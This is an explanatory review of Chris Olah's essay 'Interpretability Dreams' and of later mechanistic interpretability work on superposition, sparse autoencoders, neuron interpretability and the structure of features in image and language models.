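# Chris Olah's "Interpretability Dreams": its hopes for mechanistic interpretability and what became of them

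## What did the essay argue, and why did it treat superposition as the obstacle?

Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published the informal essay *Interpretability Dreams* on 24 May 2023. It discusses what people might learn from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. Olah's group was then working on a technical problem called superposition, and the essay describes what they hoped to do once they had solved it.

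Olah writes that nearly all the ideas in "Interpretability Dreams" had already appeared in earlier papers, and much of the essay consists of quotations from them. Olah also calls everything in it "extremely speculative and uncertain", admits that it may sound grandiose, and asks readers to treat it like ideas shared by a colleague in conversation. Given these caveats, it is fair to ask whether the essay's reasoning holds together and how much of it rested on evidence in 2023, but not to grade it as a forecast.

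A programmer writes source code, and a compiler turns it into a file that a machine can run. Engineers build a neural network without writing source code for what it learns to do. They pick an objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, and a training procedure adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the network does well at it. In a February 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said the field aims to recover something like source code from those weights. He compared this to reverse engineering the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, with no prior knowledge of it, which he considered very hard but not necessarily impossible.

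### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, here the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is the neuron's activation. For each input, a layer of 500 neurons produces 500 activations, which can be pictured as a point in a 500-dimensional space.

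The essay's vocabulary comes mostly from the Circuits thread, a series of articles about InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues opened the series with *Zoom In* (2020) while working at OpenAI. They proposed that the basic unit of a network is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed mixture of neurons. In the simplest case, the mixture contains only one neuron, which can be named after the feature.

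Their best example was a set of neurons in an early layer that detect curves. When the researchers generated images to excite one of these neurons as much as possible, they got curves. The photographs that excited it most also contained curves at the expected angle, and when the researchers rotated those photographs, the neuron stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle fired instead. The weights leading into the neuron were positive along the line of a curve. The researchers also set the weights by hand, following their own account of how the detector worked, and got something that behaved much like the original. They still conceded that the neuron might also respond to something else that was rare.

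A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. One neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars, and its incoming weights make it activate more strongly for windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Anyone who knows what the connected neurons represent can read those weights as an instruction.

This is not possible for many neurons. Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked that it was not responding to some subtle feature that cats and cars share. They called such neurons polysemantic. One problem with them is that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, which no one can examine separately.

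Neurons in language models appear to be harder to explain. The LessWrong post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that short explanations written by the later model GPT-4 accounted for more than half of a neuron's variation in only 5,203 of the roughly 307,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2, under 2 per cent. Some of that failure may be due to GPT-4's limitations, but the contrast with the curve detectors is stark.

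### More features than neurons

Why would a network mix cats with cars? InceptionV1 offered a clue. The layer after the clean car detector has no equally clean one. There the network spreads "car" over several neurons whose main job is detecting dogs. Olah and colleagues inferred that the network was saving neurons. So long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, later layers can still tell which one is present. (Nick Cammarata, one of the article's authors, has since argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1.)

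The superposition hypothesis is the general idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. This is possible because the number of directions that can be almost perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, *n*, even though only *n* can be exactly perpendicular.

Room is not proof that a network will use it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, therefore trained very small networks on artificial data, for which they knew the features because they had invented them. Each input *x* is a list of numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into fewer numbers, *h*, and then recover it:

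*h = Wx*, and then *x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)*

Each column of the matrix *W* is one feature's direction. To recover a feature, the network takes the dot product of *h* with that direction (a measure of how far *h* points that way), adds a bias *b*, which is an adjustable number, and applies the ReLU. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and *x′*, with more weight on the more important features.

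The researchers gave one such network five features and two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90 per cent it kept all five, and their directions formed a pentagon. Without the ReLU, storing more features than there are dimensions never helps, because every overlap between two directions adds error. The ReLU can make it worthwhile because it sets negative errors to zero, and a slightly negative bias lets it remove small positive ones as well.

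The pentagon is simple enough to work through by hand. The example uses five arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart, and a bias of −0.31. The dot product of two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for arrows two steps apart. An active feature has the value 1.

| Feature | Dot product when only 1 is active | Output | Dot product when 1 and 3 are active | Output |
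|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

The scheme works when only feature 1 is active: its output is 0.69, and the other four outputs are 0. The output for feature 1 is below 1 because the bias lowers it. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks compensate by making the arrows longer.

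The network fails badly when features 1 and 3 are present together. Their arrows point in largely opposite directions and mostly cancel, so the network outputs 0 for both. The remainder of the sum points exactly along feature 2, which lies between them, so the network outputs 0.31 for feature 2 even though it is absent. Making the arrows longer does not fix these errors.

Neighbouring features such as 1 and 2 reinforce each other, and both can still be recovered. But five of the ten possible pairs fail in the way just described, so the pentagon's usefulness depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is present 5 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, two or more coincide on about 2 per cent of inputs, which is tolerable given that the network gains three extra features. If each is present half the time, two or more coincide on 81 per cent of inputs, which makes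 the pentagon useless.

Two dimensions leave unusually little room for features. In a large network, their directions can be much closer to perpendicular, so several features can be active at once without too much interference. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) says that this requires far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), what matters is whether a feature's value can be recovered despite the interference.

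Networks can use superposition for computation as well as storage. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compute the absolute value of 100 features with 40 neurons. The obvious method needs two neurons per feature, or 200 in all. When the features were rare enough, the smaller network still computed a useful approximation, with every neuron serving many features. The researchers speculated that the networks people use are in effect noisy simulations of much larger ones in which each feature would have its own neuron.

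The toy results are solid, and researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced the basic ones. It is less certain how far they carry over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what to generalise, and in the February talk Olah called the evidence from large models suggestive. He also gave a good reason to expect more superposition in language models than in image models. Vertical edges are common in photographs, but Olah's own name, which many language models know, might turn up once in a hundred million words or word-fragments. A language model has to store an enormous number of such rare things, and superposition causes little interference between things that rarely appear.

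Polysemantic neurons also do not by themselves show that superposition is the cause. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and stores one feature as (1, 1) and the other as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. Yet there are no more features than neurons, and the directions are perpendicular, so the features do not interfere with each other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, makes the same point, and 2024 work found that polysemantic neurons can arise in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. In 2023 superposition was the leading explanation and had been clearly demonstrated in small models, but no one had shown that it was the right explanation for the networks Olah most wanted to understand.

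### Why start with the small parts?

Olah concedes that studying single neurons is "a very strange decision" if the real question is whether a model will deceive people. He defends it by arguing that people who start with a theory about neural networks are easily misled.

For example, suppose a researcher suspects that a certain layer of an image model detects dog heads. The usual test is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the layer's activations fitted on many pictures to predict whether a dog's head is present. The probe succeeds, and the researcher concludes that the layer contains a dog-head detector. But a probe can also succeed on the layer just before the true detector, because that layer already has neurons for snouts, fur and eyes, and a weighted sum of those predicts dog heads very well. The researcher would then have mistaken the features used to detect dog heads for the detector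 itself. Since a large network computes many things that correlate with any reasonable guess, this kind of search tends to turn up support for wrong guesses too.

A case from 2023 partly supports this. Researchers had trained a small language model on moves from the board game Othello and looked inside it for the state of the board. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" failed, which seemed to show that the model did not store the board as directions. Neel Nanda, in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, reports that the model, which plays both sides, represents each square as "mine" or "the opponent's", and that linear probes worked with those categories. So the researchers had gone wrong by assuming their own concepts, as Olah would predict. But the fix was a better probe, which did not require taking the network apart weight by weight.

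Claims about small circuits are easier to check. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen if its weights change, and for a small enough circuit they can do this by mathematical reasoning. Olah, borrowing a phrase from the 2020 article, calls this an "epistemic foundation". Mathematicians seldom work from axioms and programmers seldom write machine instructions, but both can do so when they need to check something. Interpretability researchers would likewise work with larger concepts most of the time and return to circuits to settle disputes.

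The negative half of this argument is stronger than the positive half. In the positive half, Olah writes that the approach lets one "truly determine whether statements are true". This goes further than the article it builds on, where Olah and colleagues said only that statements about a whole model could perhaps, with enough effort, break down into statements about circuits. Nobody had done that for a large model. The labels are another concern, because to say that a circuit builds a car out of windows and wheels, one must already know that the window neuron detects windows. An audience member at the February talk seems to have raised something like this point. Olah answered that a label works like a variable name in a program, and anyone who doubts it can trace its definition back, layer by layer, to the input. That answer is reasonable in principle, though Olah added that the tracing is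 a lot of work.

It also explains why superposition mattered so much. The tracing works only if the neurons at each end of a weight have definite meanings, and neurons that represent mixtures of features do not. Superposition also undermines cruder methods, such as looking for deception by checking whether a model's activations resemble those from known cases. Elhage and colleagues point out that unrelated features can overlap under superposition, so a resemblance may not indicate deception.

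### The chain of hopes

The essay argues that if researchers resolve superposition, they can find a network's true features and the circuits that connect them. They can then build larger concepts from these features and circuits, and use those concepts to understand models too big to study piece by piece. If they understand a large model this way, they might support claims about its safety.

Olah worried most about the start of this line. In the February talk, Olah said the field's value for safety would "rise or fall" on the question of superposition, and was more optimistic about the problem of model size.

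Solving superposition would give researchers a model's features partly by definition, because Elhage and colleagues use "solution to superposition" for any method that lets researchers list all of a model's features. Whether such a method existed remained open. They saw three routes: train networks that have no superposition, work out the feature directions of an ordinary network afterwards (the route that led to sparse autoencoders), or combine the two. They wrote that all of these began to look very difficult for large language models. They were hopeful mainly because superposition in the toy networks appeared and disappeared abruptly as conditions changed, so it might vanish altogether under some conditions.

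Olah told the February audience that a feature is extremely hard to define. Defining it as "a property humans can understand" would exclude any concepts a model may have that no human has. The toy-model paper settled on a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, a definition it describes as slightly circular. Olah cited the history of mathematics to show that work can go on without a definition. But a plan that depends on finding all the features assumes that there is a definite set to find.

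Olah had evidence for the next step, from circuits to larger concepts, but nearly all of it came from image models. In the essay's anatomy analogy, the Circuits thread had been tracing tiny veins, and Olah wanted to know whether networks also have hearts and lungs. Olah expected language models to have similar structure hidden behind superposition, and the essay acknowledges that this was an extrapolation.

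The essay's one encouraging case from language models is the induction head, a component that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Induction heads form in a short burst during training, which leaves a visible bump in the curve of the whole model's error, so a small mechanism explains a large-scale fact about the model. Olah imagines that some circuit causes every such bump, and that a theory of which circuits depend on which might explain why bigger models do better. The induction head is the only evidence the essay gives for this.

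Olah mostly just hopes that mechanistic interpretability can scale to large models. Even a perfect list of a model's features might be too long for anyone to read. In that case, he writes, "our hope needs to be" that the features are already organised. If they aren't, other AI systems might have to read them for us. The last step, using interpretability to make models safe, is the most tentative. Olah wants to support claims such as "a model will never lie", which cover everything a model might do, and suggests that researchers could do so by going through a complete set of features. He calls this "a vague, highly speculative idea" with a significant chance of failure.

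Superposition was the natural place to start because every later step in this chain depends on solving it. That does not mean it was the hardest step, and a complete solution would have left the later ones about as uncertain as before. In the February talk, Olah acknowledged that other useful work was possible without a solution, though the field would "surrender a great deal" if none came.

### Beauty as a motive

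The essay's stated goal is safety, but it ends with another reason for doing the work. Olah thinks neural networks contain something beautiful that would be worth finding even if there were less to fear from AI. He compares training to evolution, a simple process that produced the living world, and suggests that training might produce something just as rich. This is his reply to the common complaint that deep learning is dull science, in which people make models bigger and the results improve.

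Olah also has a practical argument. Interpretability had no agreed methods or standards, and he believes that a field in that condition learns more when researchers follow their own taste, including their sense of beauty, than when they reason backwards from a safety goal. He may be right, but taste can also lead people to see order because they want it to be there. Olah seems to have known this, since he told the February audience that the belief in hidden beauty was "only perhaps semi-rational". Elhage and colleagues, including Olah, had been similarly wary of the pentagons and tetrahedra in their toy networks, which they found almost too elegant to be true and thought were quite possibly specific to those networks.

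## Did sparse autoencoders remove the obstacle, and was it the right one?

Elhage and colleagues had listed several ways around superposition, and the one that became popular was to leave a trained network unchanged and work out its feature directions afterwards. Researchers do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. By 2024 researchers had used SAEs to extract millions of features from a commercial language model. In October 2026, one of the people who first reported superposition argued that they had misread the evidence for it.

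### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers run the model they want to study on a large amount of text and record the activations at one place inside it. Call one such record *x*. (In the toy networks *x* was the list of features. Here the features are what nobody knows.) The SAE turns *x* into a longer list, *f*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from it:

*f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)*, and then *x′ = W_d f + b_d*

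Each number in *f* measures how strongly one dictionary entry is present, and the matching column of *W_d* is that entry's direction. The bias *b_d* acts as a baseline, which the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. The other bias, *b_e*, lets it ignore weak matches. Training reduces the quantity

*‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ f_i*

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the sum of *f*, and the researchers choose its weight, λ. They also hold each column of *W_d* to length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the columns long and the numbers in *f* tiny.

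Without the penalty, a large dictionary could reproduce *x* in countless ways, most of them as unreadable as the neurons. The pentagon network, which stored five features as five arrows in two dimensions, shows how the penalty helps. Suppose only feature 1 is active, so that *x* is arrow 1. A dictionary of all five arrows can write *x* as one entry with the value 1, or as a mixture of the neighbouring arrows 2 and 5, each with a value of 1.62, for a sum of 3.24. Both answers are exact, but the penalty favours the first, which correctly shows that only feature 1 is active. The penalty also favours the correct dictionary over one with four entries pointing up, down, left and right, which could reproduce every arrow but with an average sum of about 1.26 instead of 1.

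The method can fail when features 1 and 3 are active together, because their arrows add up to 0.62 of arrow 2. The values in the correct answer sum to 2, while the wrong answer, feature 2 alone, has a value of only 0.62. The penalty grows with the sum, so training pushes the SAE toward the wrong answer. An SAE therefore works only if features are rare, as does superposition. The penalty also shrinks correct values. For a single feature with the value 1, the loss is lowest when *f* is 1 − λ/2.

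### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

In October 2023 a team at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applied this method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained dictionaries with 512 to about 131,000 entries and studied one with 4,096 most closely. Its features included ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences.

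One member of the team rated 162 features and neurons for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, without knowing which were which. The rater looked at examples from the whole range of activations, because a neuron with several meanings can seem to have only one if people look only at its strongest activations. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The only rater came from the team that had built the method, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it.

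Olah said that same month that superposition had become mainly an engineering problem. This was much more optimistic than "Interpretability Dreams" had been five months earlier, and it rested largely on results from a very small model.

*Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, tested whether the engineering would work on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Like most language models, Sonnet is a transformer. It alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which are made of neurons. Every layer reads from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. The team trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries.

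The features were often specific, and they affected behaviour. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, and when the team forced it to a very high value, the model described itself as the bridge. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token (a word or part of a word), and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. About 65 per cent of the 34 million entries in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning they never activated on a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million working features.

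Those 12 million features were far from a complete list. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London when asked, but the team found features for only about 60 per cent of them. The team thought finding every feature might take much more computing power than training the model had. In a July 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability group publishes, Olah wrote of "very significant progress" on superposition and discussed the remaining hurdles.

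### What the dictionaries miss

One way to measure how much the unexplained part matters is to replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts text. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, expresses this loss as an equivalent reduction in training compute in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. With the best SAEs of the time inserted at just one layer, a model usually predicted text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original compute. The best result Bushnaq knew of came from an OpenAI dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4, which left the model equivalent to one trained with about a tenth of the compute.

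Papers had often reported numbers that sounded much better. A common measure, "loss recovered", compares the error added by the SAE with the error added by deleting the activations altogether. In an example from a reply to Bushnaq's post, the model's prediction error is 2 normally, 3 with the SAE and 13 with the activations deleted. The SAE has recovered 10 of the 11 points, or 91 per cent, yet an error of 3 instead of 2 is a severe loss of ability. Converting errors into compute requires some guesswork about scaling curves. Another reply argues that an SAE can be useful despite a large loss, which is true if the goal is to find some interesting features but not if it is to find all of them.

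The features an SAE finds depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, one for the letters, one for the digits and one for base64 that encoded ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. Splitting is harmless when it only adds detail, but in 2024 David Chanin and colleagues described a worse problem, which they named absorption. An SAE may have a feature for "starts with S" that activates on most such words but not on "short", because the feature for "short" also encodes its first letter.

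The sparsity penalty encourages this. If "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, representing the word with both features takes activations that sum to 2. A single entry that points along their combined direction needs an activation of only 1.41. Absorption therefore lowers the penalty even when the model keeps the two properties separate, and a researcher who relies on the "starts with S" feature will find exceptions that don't exist in the model.

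Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that there may be no dictionary size that avoids these problems, since they could often break the features of a large SAE down into those of a smaller one. "Einstein", for example, became roughly "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Bushnaq gives a more basic reason for doubt. A model might store a thousand animals in a space of fifty dimensions, where each dimension is an attribute such as size or furriness. Some circuits would look up facts about elephants, while others would use the attributes, for instance to infer that a furry animal may trouble people with allergies. A researcher can write the model's activations as a sum of animals or as a sum of attributes, but adding both sums together counts everything twice. Whichever one the researcher picks, the circuits that use the other will be hard to understand.

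One objection in the replies is that the attributes are the real units, since "elephant" in this model is just a bundle of them. Bushnaq answers that some circuits respond specifically to the elephant direction, and a description in terms of attributes hides this. The answer seems right if real models contain such circuits as well as ones that respond to individual attributes, which the example assumes but does not show. If they do, the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues hoped for cannot be a single SAE dictionary.

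SAEs also assume that a longer step in a feature's direction means more of the same thing. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths when added to its activations. This shows that a direction alone need not have a fixed meaning, but not that models ordinarily use such vectors, because Hewitt had searched for one with this property.

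### Was superposition the wrong diagnosis?

These critics all accept that neurons are the wrong thing to look at, but Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes that. In the essay, Cammarata revisits the InceptionV1 circuit that seemed to store "car" among dog neurons, which Cammarata and Olah had found together in 2019. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination. The circuit was also the only one of its kind they showed, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

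Cammarata blames InceptionV1's architecture for making its late layers hard to read, and says weak tools for inspecting neurons made the problem worse. With the same model size and training data, but with architectural changes of the kind engineers have since adopted to help deep networks learn, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broad categories, such as cars in general, which larger versions divided into kinds of car. If networks pack unrelated things together when they run short of neurons, many neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things instead.

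Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. In many modern ones, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Goodfire treats these two "poles" separately. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, suggested that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function and about 7 per cent have two related functions, with 2 to 4 per cent not yet understood. Many apparent oddities come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which what a neuron detects broadens step by step. One neuron detected "iy" at first, then expanded to include "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

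The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against relying too heavily on the number. The contrast with the median score of 0 in *Towards Monosemanticity* is less direct than it looks, because that rating covered weak activations as well as strong ones, did not separate the poles, and concerned a model with 512 neurons.

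*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that this difference in method matters. It tested how well an evaluator could tell one unit's examples from another's. On the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as features from transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to imitate an MLP layer. On examples from the whole range of activations, neurons did noticeably worse. The raters of 2023 and the auditors of 2026 could therefore both have been right about the examples they looked at. The remaining question is whether weak activations matter to what the model does.

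### Do the weak activations matter?

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), addresses this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's prediction error by 2.9 per cent. By this measure, the weak activations do little, at least on average.

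Tigges and colleagues then sorted each neuron's strong activations by the circuits involved: which earlier parts of the model had caused them and which later parts used them. Most neurons had one such role, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, which a second model used to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text seldom resembles what a specialised neuron responds to. In a harder test, the second model simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting the simulated values for the deleted neuron repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

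Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, asked in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* what a neuron contributes to the model's answer as well as what makes it activate. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. Both times it contributes "John" to the answer, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

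Neurons had already worked well as parts of circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement in a model. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 published transcoders, whose learned features were meant to replace neurons, and found that in late layers around half of the features active at any time were close copies of single neurons.

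Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and picked the best transcoder feature and the best neuron for each. The text that activated the feature most strongly contained the phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, while the figure for neurons was close to zero. Olah expected superposition in language models mainly because of specific, rare items like these, and single neurons do not seem to represent them.

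### How the replies fared

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated Goodfire's deletion test on 23 open models, holding the rise in error at the same 2.9 per cent. Within each family of ordinary models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token, or 37.9 per cent of the total. The largest needed about 286,000, or 21.5 per cent.

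This does not refute Cammarata, whose claim is about what each neuron means, not how many a model uses at once. The largest Gemma 3 model also has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the 20-fold rise in the number used is slower than the model's growth. But the number matters a great deal to anyone who wants to read a computation, because it comes to an average of roughly 4,600 neurons per layer for a single token across the largest model's 62 layers. An SAE in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet uses fewer than 300 features, but it gets that shorter list by leaving out much more.

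inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire had left untouched a "shared" expert that is active on every token. Counting it, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons and not 7.8 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the model sorts tokens among experts. Nobody has yet shown whether this is true of the model Goodfire used.

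Better-known researchers were less enthusiastic about what the essay meant for the field. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives three of their reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. His criticism is unlikely to be a defence of SAEs, since *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on his own site, mocks SAE training as more art than science. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture.

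These comments date from October, before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements, so "hunch" is now too harsh. Hilton's objection still holds, because a label for every neuron would not explain how hundreds of thousands of them work together. A deletion that raises the average error by 2.9 per cent on ordinary text could also remove something that matters only in rare cases. That is a problem because people took up this research partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

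Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition may exist elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. One reason Linsefors doesn't expect it in the neurons is that a method for splitting a model's weights into simple parts found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there were neurons. Linsefors's view fits most of the evidence from 2026. If it is right, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which worked on the residual stream, addressed a real problem.

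Neurons in different layers communicate through the residual stream, so compression there would affect the connections between them. Anthropic researchers measured this effect in the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). Their model can predict the final "E" of ACETYLCHOLINE after the fragment "IN". Yet the strongest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection is a side effect of squeezing too many connections through too few dimensions. It is therefore risky to read a weight as an instruction, as Olah and colleagues did with their car detector, even when the meaning at both ends is clear. The researchers could remove the least effective 70 per cent of connections with almost no loss of performance, but the useful ones that remained still outnumbered the original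 model's parameters.

### What the car circuit settled

Olah had defended studying small circuits by arguing that they give researchers firm ground to return to in a dispute. The car circuit was one of the best-known examples, and one of its two discoverers now says they both misunderstood it. The neuron that responds to cats and cars is also disputed. Olah and colleagues had ruled out a subtle feature common to both, but according to *Media Monitor*'s summary, Cammarata now says the neuron responds to a V shape they share.

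In Olah's favour, people can settle much of this by looking at the network. Whether any later neuron reads "car" from the dog neurons depends on particular weights, which anyone who doubts the answer can inspect. But the same weights were available in 2020, and an unchecked, possibly mistaken reading still helped set the direction of the field for six years.

The 2020 article also concluded that "car" activated some dog neurons because this saved space, but the circuit's weights could show only that the activation happened. Explaining why training produced this arrangement requires a comparison with networks trained under other conditions. Cammarata's best evidence against the space-saving explanation comes from such a comparison, with retrained versions of InceptionV1 that had no more neurons than the original but did not mix unrelated things.

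## Did larger-scale structure and universality turn up in language models?

A large model has millions of units to understand, whether the right units are neurons or SAE features. Olah hoped they would be organised like a large database, which people can understand because its entries follow a pattern. He also hoped that different networks would share features and circuits, so that work on one model would help with the next. Researchers have since found a good deal of structure in language models, but they found it in separate pieces and often had to know what to look for.

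### What the image models showed

The simplest pattern is a feature family, a group of similar features that differ along one variable. InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors in one such family, each for a different angle. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found that the weights between families follow the same pattern. A curve detector receives positive weights from earlier detectors for the same angle and negative weights from those for the opposite angle. If *T* rotates a feature by some amount, then approximately

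*W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))*

Ignoring position in the image, ten detectors feeding ten others have 100 connections. If each connection depends only on the difference in angle between its two detectors, ten numbers describe all 100. The researchers illustrated this with units chosen for their clean weights, so the reduction across the whole network is probably smaller.

Grouping features into families doesn't show where they sit in a network. Many of InceptionV1's layers consist of four parallel branches, which cannot exchange information until they rejoin. In *Branch Specialization* (2021), Voss, Goh and colleagues found all 30 curve-related features of one layer in a single branch, which held only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. The odds of this happening by chance are below 1 in 10²⁰. The larger image patches that this branch processes don't seem to explain the result on their own, because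 the matching branch one layer earlier specialises in telling colour from black and white and has no curve features.

Voss and colleagues then looked at networks whose early layers have no branches. They used the sizes of the weights between the first two layers to compute the main ways neurons differ in their connections. The largest difference separated colour from black and white, and the second separated fine patterns from coarse ones. Olah found this more encouraging than the branches because it suggested that researchers could recover a map of the features from the weights alone.

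Weight banding is a layer-wide pattern in which the weights in the last convolutional layer form horizontal stripes. It appears in many image models. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images rotated by 90 degrees, and the stripes rotated too. These networks average over all positions just before classifying an image, and the stripes may preserve some information about vertical position that the averaging would destroy. Removing the averaging eliminated the stripes in two of three standard networks.

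Branch specialization was hard to see in InceptionV1's later layers, which Olah attributed to superposition, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offered a way to check. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used them to find curve detectors for angles that no single neuron covered, which filled gaps in the curve detector family. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, reports that features for animals and their poses are concentrated in one type of branch across several later layers. This fits Olah's explanation, but Bozoukov gives examples instead of a full count, and in one of the layers only about 40 to 60 per cent of a typical animal-part feature lay in that type of branch. Gorton also found that many features spread across branches.

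### A map with related features close together

Olah expected language models to have similar order, hidden by superposition. The essay's explanation seems to be missing some words, but the argument appears to be that overlapping features interfere when they are active together. Related features are often active together, so a network should store them far apart and let unrelated ones overlap. The neurons would then look disorganized, and undoing superposition should reveal the order.

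Researchers using SAEs have found something closer to the opposite. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) points out that both of Anthropic's SAE papers had noticed neighbourhoods of related features that point in similar directions. Such closeness can be useful in the pentagon network when features often occur together, because neighbouring features reinforce each other and features two steps apart cancel. A larger network has room to make such features perpendicular, so the pentagon shows only that closeness need not be harmful.

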